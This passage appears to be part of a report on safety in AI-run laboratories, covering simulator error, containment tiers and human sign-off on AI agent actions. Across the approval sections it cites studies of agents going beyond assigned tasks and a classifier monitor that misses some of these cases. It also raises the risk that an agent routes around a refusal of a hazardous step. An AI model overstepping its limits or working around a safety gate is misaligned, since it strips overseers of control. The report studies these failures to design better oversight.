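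An average can also hide poor performance on one kind of limit. If 3,000 bad proposals cover ten kinds of limit equally, each kind gets 300 trials, and the bound for each is about 1%. A laboratory that worries most about overheating should therefore run more trials on overheating.

Future proposals may also differ from the test set. A gate tested only on calibration scripts may do badly on a new type of experiment, and a selector that learns from the gate's results may start to favour experiments that exploit the simulator's errors. The best source of test cases is probably the log of real proposals, to which people who know the equipment can add extra bad ones. Wang and colleagues plan a long unattended run to measure how often the risky code patterns occur in normal work.

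### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

Even a perfect checker can approve a bad experiment if the simulated record is wrong. The size of that error depends heavily on what the simulation has to predict.

Liquid flow through a tube is fairly easy to simulate. For their self-building laboratory, Bai and colleagues had an AI agent build and calibrate a model of a chemistry platform that pumps packets of liquid through narrow tubing. In 12 runs that the agent hadn't used for calibration, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes, the liquid arrived within 1.4 seconds of the predicted time. The team used a plain solvent and kept the lamp that drives the reactions off, so the runs tested only the model of the flow. Bai and colleagues warn that their collision checks cover only the geometry in the model, and that chemical hazards need additional checks during the real run.

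Handling small amounts of liquid can go wrong even without a reaction. VERID's simulator tracks volumes, containers and pipette tips, but it doesn't model how well two liquids mix. In one VERID experiment, an agent diluted four dyes in 11 steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. For three of the dyes, each step reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5, because dense dye stayed at the bottom of the wells, where the pipette picked it up again. At 1.45 per step, 11 steps would dilute a dye about 60-fold instead of 2,048-fold. After the agent raised the pipette tips by 1.5 mm and mixed from bottom to top, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

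In another VERID experiment, the gate prevented a collision but approved a replacement plan that spoiled the measurement. The agent proposed lowering eight pipette tips into a trough to mix the dye. The simulator rejected this because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was only 71.2 mm long. The agent switched to seven tips, and the new plan passed. But mixing left a film of dye inside the seven tips, which later added about 41% too much dye to the samples. Only the eighth tip, which had stayed dry, delivered the right amount, but it seemed to be delivering too little.

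With powders, a simulation can be close on average and still rank the designs wrongly. *Tool-Policy Co-Design for Powder Weighing in Laboratory Automation* (2026) compares three tools for dispensing 15 mg. The simulated errors were 0.97, 0.94 and 0.85 mg, while the real ones were 1.31, 0.91 and 1.10 mg, so the third tool was best in simulation but the second was best in reality. The paper attributes this to differences between the simulator and the physical setup, including variations from 3D printing. However, the real errors varied by about a milligram, so the change in ranking could also be chance. The real errors also depended on the powder, with the second tool off by 0.55 mg for sand and 1.85 mg for semolina.

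Predictions about biology are much less reliable. The VERID paper reports that when researchers use software to design proteins that bind to a target, 60% to more than 80% of the top-ranked designs typically fail in the laboratory. Some don't form at all, and others fold wrongly. These models are still useful for choosing what to try, because finding a design that works takes fewer experiments than it would by testing at random. But they would give a gate little basis for deciding whether a new protein was harmless.

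*Safe-SDL* calls for simulations accurate enough that safe behaviour in the model guarantees safe behaviour in reality. A laboratory may manage this for volumes and collisions, but it should measure the simulation's error before relying on it. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026), which describes a pipetting robot with a digital twin, recommends testing the simulator on recipes not used to build it and rechecking acceptance thresholds later. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that a digital twin used for decisions must report how far ahead its estimates hold and with what confidence.

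The laboratory can then build the measured error into its limits. If the simulated temperature of the leaf-dye vessel has been up to 4 °C too low in such tests, the gate should refuse anything predicted to exceed 76 °C, even though the real limit is 80 °C. This margin covers only conditions like those tested. The error could easily be larger for an untested reaction that gives off heat.

For new chemistry, a small real experiment is often more informative than a simulation. The laboratory could try 1 mL of a mixture before allowing 50 mL, monitoring the temperature throughout. It would still have to allow for the change of scale, because a vessel of the same shape with 50 times the volume has about 3.7 times less surface per millilitre and so loses heat more slowly. If a steady reaction kept the small vessel 2 °C above room temperature, it could keep the large one more than 7 °C above, or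 hotter still if the extra warmth sped up the reaction.

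## Assigning experiments to containment tiers

Even a 1 mL trial of a new mixture needs some protection in case the mixture proves hazardous. With containment tiers, a laboratory doesn't have to decide afresh how much protection each experiment needs. Biologists have the most experience with tiers, because they have graded work with dangerous microbes for decades.

### The four biosafety levels

Biologists in the United States use four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. Each combines working practices, safety equipment and building design, and adds to the controls of the level below. ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements*, a US government guide, describes them in detail. The table gives the main additions at each level.

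| Level | Microbes | Practices | Safety equipment | Facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Standard laboratory hygiene, on an open bench | Coats, gloves and eye protection | A sink and doors |
| BSL-2 | A moderate danger if someone inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin | Restricted access during work | A biosafety cabinet for anything that might splash or form an infectious mist | Self-closing doors and an eyewash |
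| BSL-3 | May spread through the air and cause potentially lethal infections | Controlled access at all times and medical monitoring of staff | A cabinet for all work | Two interlocked doors, and air that flows inward |
| BSL-4 | A high risk of life-threatening infection through the air, with no vaccine or treatment | A change of clothes on entry and a shower on exit | A sealed cabinet or an air-supplied suit | A separate building or isolated zone with its own air supply |

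The level belongs to a project, not permanently to a microbe. The lead researcher, biosafety staff and a committee choose it together after a risk assessment. The main US manual is CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) produces with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It is advisory, and its core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", because no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from an association of biosafety professionals, outlines the manual's six-step approach:

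1. Identify the hazards of the microbe or toxin, such as how it infects people and how ill they become.
2. Identify the hazards of the procedure. Stony Brook University gives producing aerosols and working with sharps or animals as examples.
3. Choose the biosafety level and any extra precautions.
4. Review the assessment with a biosafety professional, other experts and the institution's biosafety committee.
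5. Check that staff are proficient and that the safety equipment works.
6. Revisit the assessment regularly and change the precautions if necessary.

Biologists sort microbes into four risk groups, according to how much harm they do and whether treatment exists. A microbe's risk group does not by itself determine the biosafety level (BSL) it needs, because the real risk also depends on the procedure and on how competent the staff are. People often assume that a group 3 microbe always needs BSL-3. In a draft of its manual's fourth edition, WHO traces this misconception to the way earlier editions presented the groups and levels.

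The containment level for work with HIV depends on the quantity of virus and the procedure. Under the NIH Guidelines for research with engineered genetic material, staff can handle infected blood samples at level 2. If they work with concentrated virus, they can stay in a level 2 room but must use level 3 practices and equipment. Industrial volumes need a level 3 facility.

### Graded approvals

The NIH Guidelines also grade who has to agree. Each institution has a biosafety committee, and the riskiest experiments need approval from NIH too.

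| Who has to approve | Example |
|---|---|
| The NIH Director and the committee, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control |
| NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee | Cloning genes for the most potent toxins |
| The committee, together with any other regulators involved | Transferring genes into human participants |
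| The committee, before work starts | Most genetic engineering of disease-causing microbes, or growing more than 10 litres of culture |
| The committee, but work may start as soon as the researcher notifies it | Experiments whose components all come from harmless bacteria and other simple organisms |
| Nobody | Exempt experiments |

In uncertain cases, the default is caution, and researchers who want less containment must justify it. If an organism contains genetic material from several sources, NIH suggests starting from the highest risk group among them and assuming that every piece will work as it did in its original host. If researchers put DNA from a group 4 microbe into a harmless one, they need level 4 containment until they demonstrate that the DNA is only a "totally and irreversibly defective fraction" of the original, after which they may use level 2.

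### The draft policy of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace these Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules from engineered genetic material to toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that spread) and natural microbes that cause human disease. The rules would cover all such laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects with other funding. A company that takes no NIH money wouldn't have to follow them, although NIH encourages it to.

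The draft reduces the six approval categories to three. NIH and the committee would both review the riskiest or most uncertain work, the committee alone would review most of the rest, and one member or a small group could approve low-risk work and minor amendments. Institutions currently send NIH annual updates on their committees. Under the draft, they would instead submit a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years (NIH 2026, table of changes).

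NIH mentions AI only once in the draft, when it defines a novel agent and gives the example of an organism "generated by synthetic biology in conjunction with artificial intelligence". The draft has no provision for robots or for software that chooses experiments. Its rules would still apply to a self-driving laboratory, because they depend on the material and the procedure, regardless of who or what does the work. If an AI system designed a novel agent and the CDC/NIH manual gave no containment level for it, both NIH and the committee would have to approve the work.

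The rule on changes could cause more difficulty, because a selector may change the experiment every few minutes. The committee would approve a project for up to three years, but it or its delegate would have to review any change that might affect the risk assessment before the work went ahead. If the committee approves a range of experiments at the start, choices within that range probably wouldn't count as changes. But this is unclear in the draft, and much would depend on how the application described the range.

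Comments closed on 19 October. The new rules are to take effect six months after NIH publishes the final policy, so institutions have to follow the current Guidelines until at least April 2027.

### Proposals for self-driving laboratories

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes the most direct call for something comparable in self-driving laboratories. It recommends physical containment standards for these laboratories, with stop conditions under which experiments should halt for review, and lists this among four near-term priorities.

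GovAI thinks policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents are frequent but usually minor, and AI is likely to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it. Some of these people will be hobbyists or poorly funded laboratories with good intentions but no biosafety staff. NIH has little authority over anyone it doesn't fund, so GovAI also proposes that insurers, funders and investors consider biosafety standards, and that developers require biosafety certification before giving access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities.

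Under the NIH draft, institutions would have to report equipment failures at BSL-3 and BSL-4 that might have caused a release, even if the backup systems worked. A self-driving laboratory could apply the same principle to its stop conditions and stop whenever a backup has to act. If the thermal cut-out on the leaf-dye vessel trips at 80 °C, nothing has overheated, but the software limit that should have acted earlier has failed, so continuing would leave the cut-out as the only protection.

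GovAI also wants a central registry of incidents and near misses involving AI and biology, but this requires people to be willing to report them. According to Tradeline, one university has collected near-miss reports for at least a decade and thinks they have probably prevented accidents and infections. The NIH draft would create a national centre for voluntary, confidential reports, and NIH would not use them to penalize an institution unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. A robot's log can record near misses without a voluntary report, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a near miss.

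### An illustrative four-tier scheme

The scheme below only illustrates what a containment standard might look like. No regulator or laboratory has adopted it, and its tier numbers don't correspond to biosafety levels. It grades a campaign on five factors before accounting for any protections.

| Factor | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility of the worst outcome | Cleaning up or restoring a copy is enough | Somebody has to replace supplies or a part | Lasting damage inside the laboratory | Lasting damage outside it |
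| Quantity, if everything within reach spills or reacts | One person can clean up with a cloth | One person needs a spill kit | People have to leave the room | It affects people outside the building |
| Novelty | People have used these materials together before | Familiar materials in new combinations | A material that nobody has fully identified, or one that changes during the campaign | Nobody can say what kind of result to expect |
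| Ability to spread | Nothing multiplies or copies itself | It multiplies, but is already common and harmless outside | It might survive outside, where it is not yet found | It might spread outside and do harm |
| Simulator, for the quantities that the limits depend on | Tests have measured its error across the permitted range | Tests have measured its error for the machine, and roughly for the experiment | Tests cover only the machine | Nobody has tested it |

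The campaign's tier is its highest score on any factor. A campaign that scored 1 on four factors and 4 on ability to spread would average 1.6, which would be misleading because using a small amount of material does little to reduce the risk if the material can replicate.

The tier then determines how the laboratory runs the campaign:

| Tier | Permitted vocabulary | Containment | Gate | Approval |
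|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unit operations in any permitted order | Open bench with a spill tray | Software checks bounds and totals for the whole protocol | The laboratory manager approves the campaign |
| 2 | The same, with a stricter reagent allowlist | Vented enclosure, thermal cut-out and separate waste bottle | Tier 1 checks, a table of incompatible materials and a simulated run | Somebody outside the project also approves the campaign |
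| 3 | Approved methods with a few blanks | Locked enclosure with filtered air; staff treat the waste before it leaves | Tier 2 checks and a small trial of anything new | A safety committee approves the campaign, and a named person approves each round |
| 4 | One approved method with every value fixed | Specialists design it for the experiment | Tier 3 checks and an independent review of the prediction | The committee approves each experiment, and a person starts it |

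The vocabulary becomes coarser as the tiers rise, and by tier 4 the selector can only suggest experiments.

Three harmless campaigns show how the grading works. The first is the original leaf-dye study, which uses only water and salt solution. In the second, a robot grows baker's yeast in sugar water and measures how quickly the yeast produces gas at different temperatures and with different amounts of sugar. In the third, the robot keeps 20 jars of sourdough starter, a mixture of wild yeasts and bacteria in flour and water. Each day it picks the jar whose starter rose fastest and uses that starter to begin the next 20.

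| Campaign | Reversibility | Quantity | Novelty | Ability to spread | Simulator | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf dye | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baker's yeast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sourdough | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Baker's yeast is in tier 2 because it multiplies and the simulator can predict its growth only roughly. The designer can still limit the gas it produces, because one gram of table sugar can yield at most about 0.3 litres of carbon dioxide. With two grams in each jar, a vent that can handle 0.6 litres per jar is enough, however fast the yeast grows.

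The sourdough campaign scores higher because its material keeps changing. After 50 rounds of selecting the fastest-rising jar, the jars may contain a different mixture from the one assessed at the start. Home bakers do much the same thing without any enclosure, so tier 3 is stricter than necessary for sourdough.

The factors also apply to code-execution loops, with degrees of isolation instead of enclosures. The loop that tunes a model to sort customer messages would be in tier 1, because restoring a copy undoes anything it can do. If it could also e-mail the customers, somebody would have to judge whether an apology would undo the harm from the worst message it might send.

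### Moving between tiers

Software can stop a campaign and send it to a higher tier, but only a person should be able to move it to a lower one. Moving up takes more than changing a setting, because nobody can put a vented enclosure around a vessel that is already foaming. The laboratory has to stop, bring the equipment to a safe condition, and restart when the new containment is ready. In this scheme, a campaign stops for regrading when any of these things happens:

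- Somebody proposes a new instruction or material.
- A reading differs from the simulated value by more than the simulator's measured error.
- A backup device, such as a thermal cut-out or relief valve, has to act.
- A test shows that the material has changed since the last assessment.

The leaf-dye campaign moves to tier 2 when the researchers add vinegar and baking soda, because these are familiar materials in a new combination. It can return to tier 1 if they remove the baking soda and go back to combinations they have used before.

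A campaign can also move to a lower tier if people learn more about it. NIH's draft has a similar rule for microbes in risk groups 3 and 4. Before a committee lowers their containment for the first time, it must send NIH its risk assessment and supporting data, such as evidence that a modified microbe is less able to cause harm, and wait for permission.

Successful runs can also justify a lower score. After 300 independent yeast experiments in which the gas stayed in the predicted range, the upper bound on the rate of surprises is about 1%, so the laboratory might lower the simulator score to 1. The yeast campaign would still be in tier 2, because yeast multiplies. In the sourdough campaign, 300 successful runs would be much weaker evidence, since the next run uses a culture that didn't exist during the earlier ones. To move the sourdough campaign to tier 2, the laboratory would have to identify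 the microbes in each round and test how well the simulator predicts their growth.

### What changes when software chooses the experiments

A biosafety committee normally knows which microbe it is assessing and roughly what people will do with it. In a self-driving laboratory, the committee approves a campaign before anyone knows which experiments the selector will choose, and a committee that meets monthly could not review each experiment as it is chosen.

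Biosafety levels are also designed for rooms with people in them. A robot doesn't need gloves or eye protection, and keeping people out removes one of the main risks, staff infection. But it also leaves nobody to smell gas or notice a puddle. Checks on staff proficiency need a replacement too, such as regular tests of the pumps, sensors and gates. A standard for self-driving laboratories therefore can't copy the biosafety manual's equipment lists unchanged.

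The larger problem is what the committee should grade. One answer is the permitted set, meaning every experiment that the vocabulary, reagents and bounds allow. Write S for this set, e for an experiment in it, and gᵢ(e) for the experiment's score on factor i. If the worst permitted experiment determines the tier, then

tier(S) = max over e in S of max over i of gᵢ(e)

The committee can apply this rule without listing every experiment. For quantity, it can assume that everything within the robot's reach goes into one vessel. For ability to spread, it can check whether anything on the shelf multiplies. Adding an instruction or reagent never lowers the tier, and removing one never raises it. After an addition, the committee therefore has to grade only the experiments that the addition makes possible, although these include its combinations with everything already permitted.

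### Grading by the worst permitted outcome

This rule accounts for optimizer pressure, which can make rare experiments likely. Suppose a laboratory has 40 reagents, and 12 of the 91,390 possible sets of four belong in tier 3 and the rest in tier 1. A selector that picked 200 sets at random would have about a 2.6% chance of including at least one of the 12, but an optimizer could be much more likely to include one if those mixtures also gave the best results.

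US biology policy has moved in the same direction. In July 2026, the government announced a policy that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means research that could make a biological agent more harmful. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy replaces rules based mainly on lists of named agents. It covers research on any agent if there is a substantial risk of certain outcomes and the consequences for society could be serious. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the provision for case-by-case oversight in grey areas because no number of lists could cover everything that research might produce. Lists are even more likely to be incomplete when software generates the experiments.

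One objection is that this over-classifies most work. In the example, 12 mixtures would put all 91,390 in tier 3, so even combining salt, sugar, water and food colouring would require a locked enclosure and committee review. The stricter tier would also slow the campaign. NIH seems to recognize this problem in biology, since one aim of its draft is "removing red tape for low-risk research".

Possible outcomes are also harder to agree on than names on a list. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the July policy's vague wording will complicate the rules. A self-driving laboratory has an advantage because its permitted actions are written down, so two reviewers can calculate the same maximum volume from the same stock, though they may still disagree about what an untested mixture could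 do.

A laboratory could avoid most over-classification by using a software gate to block the 12 mixtures and grading only what remains. The campaign would then be in tier 1, but only as long as the gate worked. The NIH Guidelines set a cautious precedent by letting researchers lower physical containment by one level in some plant experiments if there is also a biological barrier, for example if a virus can spread only through an insect that isn't present. A self-driving laboratory could likewise let a well-tested gate lower the tier by only one, from 3 to 2.

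Removing a reagent should count for more than blocking it in software. If all 12 mixtures to be excluded contain the same reagent, removing it leaves 39 reagents and 82,251 sets of four, all in tier 1. Losing 9,139 sets to exclude 12 would be wasteful, but the laboratory can run the 9,139 as a separate campaign in tier 3, or in tier 2 with a well-tested gate. About 90% of the original mixtures then need only the open bench.

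## Deciding where a person must sign off

Containment tiers determine who must approve a campaign, but an approval protects only against problems the reviewer can see at the time. A laboratory can ask a person to approve every action, the limits of a whole campaign, or only the actions that software flags as exceptions.

### Approving every action

Suppose a reviewer in the leaf-dye laboratory sees each instruction before it runs, and the next one is "add 2 mL of vinegar". The reviewer can judge whether vinegar belongs in the experiment and whether 2 mL is a sensible amount, but can't tell that this addition would exceed the gas limit unless the screen also shows what is already in the vessel.

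*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in office work. In one scenario, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable.

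Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
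| The same information, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance, and there was no gain when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests. The volunteers were unpaid and knew little about the fictional users' work, so experienced reviewers might do better. But bad requests would be much rarer in a real laboratory, which could make them easier to miss.

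### Approving a campaign's limits

A person who approves a campaign's limits doesn't see the individual experiments, but they can judge whether the objective is worthwhile, whether the reagents should be used together and how bad the worst permitted outcome would be. They also have time to ask a colleague or look something up, because no experiment is paused until they decide.

This kind of approval misses dangerous combinations that nobody thought of and anything that changes later. For example, if a supplier sends vinegar at twice the usual strength, every experiment can stay within the approved volumes, but mixing 3 mL of it with 5 mL of baking soda solution could produce 61 mL of gas when the software calculates 37 mL.

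### Approving only exceptions

Software can also run routine actions by itself and require a person's approval for the rest. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that he recommends adding a sentence to an AI system's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Enforcing this rule in software would be safer, because a model can fail to follow its instructions.

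When software decides which actions need a person's approval, the reviewer gets fewer requests and can look into each one, but never sees a dangerous action that the software treats as routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that takes over most approvals in the company's coding agent. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

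*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared close equivalents of all three arrangements. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

| Arrangement | Unwanted actions blocked | Average number of requests | Average time spent |
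|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model referred some actions to the person | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person set rules in advance | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The advance rules did worst mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Detecting unwanted actions is therefore of limited use if people then approve them. In the second group, the model referred all seven unwanted actions to participants, who still approved 46% of them.

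Yan's study has some weaknesses. Nothing real was at stake, and some participants may have wanted a lounge pass. More than half of the people who set advance rules joined after random assignment had ended, although the results were similar without them. The difference between advance rules and model referral was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the results suggest that a campaign's limits should mostly be firm, such as "never heat above 80 °C", because a rule like "ask before heating above 80 °C" leaves the decision to somebody who may be busy and inclined to agree.

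### The Toronto campaign

Liu and colleagues used one approval for the whole campaign in the Toronto dye study. People mixed the reactions by hand in the 28 wells, let them run for 16 hours and then stopped them chemically. The agent then measured the wells with an instrument that separates each sample's components and identifies them by mass. It chose the order, submitted the samples, interpreted the results and decided which wells to measure again.

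The agent drafted the campaign's limits from the researcher's requirements. The researcher then saw an approval card listing the objective, the measurement method, the injection volume, the budget of 20 injections and the allowed wells. Approving the card was the only sign-off for the campaign, but the researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could use the instrument. The separate switch is useful because the researcher may approve the plan while a colleague is still working on the machine.

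Many of the agent's 465 tool calls only read files or analysed data. The 12 that the software refused or deferred break down as follows:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet enabled execution | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent was repeating an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
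| The instrument's queue of 20 runs was full | 1 |

Each refusal included an explanation, and the agent adjusted. When execution was off, it posted its request in the project's shared workspace for the researcher to review. It resubmitted the wells one at a time when another session was using the instrument, and waited when the queue was full. It never exceeded the injection budget or submitted an unapproved method.

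The agent was instructed to treat a refusal as information it could use to correct its next attempt. This works well when the refusal is due to a full queue, but it could be dangerous if a gate refuses an experiment as hazardous and the agent looks for another way to run it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives when a person denies permission. Anthropic's classifier allows some retries but hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A laboratory could hand over after the first refusal that concerns a chemical hazard.

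The longest period without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the campaign, so this period provides little evidence of how the checks would handle a problem overnight. Liu and colleagues didn't test the emergency stop or the button that cancels the agent's current turn. Neither would have interrupted an injection already running on the instrument.

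The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells, and the agent correctly flagged the other two as probable failed transfers. Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye and agreed with it. In a measurement campaign, this kind of review can happen afterwards because a wrong interpretation does no physical harm.

### What the Toronto approval didn't cover

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to handle this change. The agent couldn't have raised its own budget, but the software accepted the new number in the campaign's record without any of the checks applied to the original. A sign-off procedure therefore needs an easy way to make amendments, or people with good reasons will bypass it.

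The instrument ran 32 injections in all, of which the campaign used exactly 20. The other 12 took place outside the campaign and didn't count towards the budget, including 11 that the agent submitted before the researcher approved the campaign. A limit meant to protect equipment or control waste should count everything the equipment does, whether or not it is part of a campaign.

The lack of a check for chemical hazards mattered little in Toronto, because chemists had reviewed the reactions and people had stopped the reactions before the agent took over. However, Liu and colleagues next want the agent to choose new reactions, which an operator or an automated system would prepare. An approval card that lists only the method, volume, budget and wells would then be inadequate, because the reviewer would also need to see which mixtures the limits allow and their hazards.

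### How much time approval takes

Approving each of the 465 calls separately, at one minute per call, would have taken 7.75 hours. A single approval for the campaign would have been about 15 times faster, even if the researcher had spent half an hour on the approval card.

People often take much less than a minute per decision. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, 465 decisions would take about two to five hours. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds per action, and at that pace the total would be about an hour. But the fastest group in Hossain and colleagues' study also approved the most bad requests, so much of the time saved would come from checking less.

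A laboratory could reduce the load by letting the agent read and analyse data freely and requiring approval only before each injection. The agent submitted 31 injections, so this would have taken about half an hour of attention. Availability would have been a bigger problem, because the agent submitted 13 wells during the 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message, and each would have had to wait until somebody answered. For a campaign that runs overnight, approving every injection means either staffing the laboratory or leaving the instrument idle.

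### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems that supervise the same coding agent. One asks a person to approve five actions a day, and the other asks for 500 approvals. By the 300th harmless request, the person using the second system is likely to click "approve" out of habit. On this view, every unnecessary question uses up attention that the reviewer may need later for a dangerous request.

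Coding agents provide the most data on this. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably safe. But users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may think harder about a whole plan than about a single step, which would favour having them approve whole campaigns, or it could just be that a plan contains more to disagree with.

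Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

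The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone. In this test, asking a person to check everything the classifier approved would therefore have added a lot of work but very little protection.

These results warrant caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the experiment to justify making automatic review the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Testers who saw 50 requests before the dangerous one may have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the drop. Chemists who handle acid would probably pay more attention, though nobody has run the same experiment with them.

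Frequent requests can also lead people to turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't give them enough information. For example, permission to run a script named "setup.py" covers whatever code is inside it.

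Other evidence suggests that people can supervise agents effectively. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, although they paid less attention to the rest of the page. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Watching for surprises may suit people better than answering hundreds of approval requests. In a laboratory, though, this works only if someone can still intervene, and a reaction may go too fast for that.

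### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. It can occur even with a single request, so asking for approval less often doesn't solve it. The Toronto approval card is vulnerable to it because the agent drafted the limits on its own work. A reviewer can easily check the budget on the card but may not notice that a limit is missing. One remedy is for the reviewer to write down the most important limits before seeing the draft.

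R&D World reports that an expert user of AutoLabs, which writes protocols for a laboratory robot, missed errors that included caps assigned to the wrong plate and an unwanted delay that disabled a timed experiment. The test didn't measure how well the expert checks protocols written by people, so it doesn't show that the expert missed these errors because of trust in the machine. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the results were less accurate than when it proceeded alone. This is some evidence that a sign-off point should name somebody who knows the chemistry and the equipment, rather than just whoever is on duty.

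Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, and they haven't yet tested whether people would notice the error. They recommend linking each claim to the recorded events behind it and marking any missing evidence. For a reaction, the summary could link the predicted gas volume to the pump records, the reagent concentrations and the calculation.

### Changing the limits

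Before a campaign begins, the laboratory should decide how its limits can be changed. The following procedure is a suggestion, not an established standard. The AI system may propose a change, but only a person can approve it. If the change loosens a limit, the approver should not be the person who requested it.

| Change | Who approves it | What to check or retest | Which earlier approvals lapse |
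|---|---|---|---|
| A larger budget | The campaign's original approver | Stocks, waste capacity and equipment time | The approval of the old budget |
| A new reagent or concentration | A chemist outside the project | Its combinations with every permitted reagent, including in the waste | The campaign's approval, until somebody has graded the new combinations |
| A new instruction | The person responsible for the equipment and a safety reviewer | The instruction itself, then its interactions with all the others | The campaign's approval and any stored approvals of protocols |
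| A new sensor, pump or simulator | The person responsible for the equipment | Calibration, and a set of experiments that the gate should refuse | Approvals that relied on the old part |
| A new AI model | The campaign's original approver | Past proposals, including some that the gate refused | Any permission based on the old model's record |

Approving a larger budget should be quick. In Toronto, each measurement used 0.6 mL of solvent per minute for seven minutes, so ten more would have produced 42 mL of waste and taken at least 70 minutes. A form could show these figures beside the old and new budgets. After approval, the software would save the new limits as a separate version with the approver's name and the reason, and it would reject any direct edit to the record. The approver should also consider how the agent will use the extra budget, since Liu and colleagues' later replays suggest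 that a larger budget can change the agent's search strategy.

New reagents need more work because adding one to a shelf of 40 creates 40 new pairs, 780 sets of three and 9,880 sets of four. The chemist can reduce this number by permitting the new reagent only in certain recipes. The laboratory doesn't need to retest combinations without the new reagent unless they share a vessel or waste bottle with it.

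A new instruction may affect the safety of the existing ones. If a laboratory adds "seal the vessel", it has to recheck "heat" and every other instruction that could raise the pressure, because the earlier checks assumed an open vessel.

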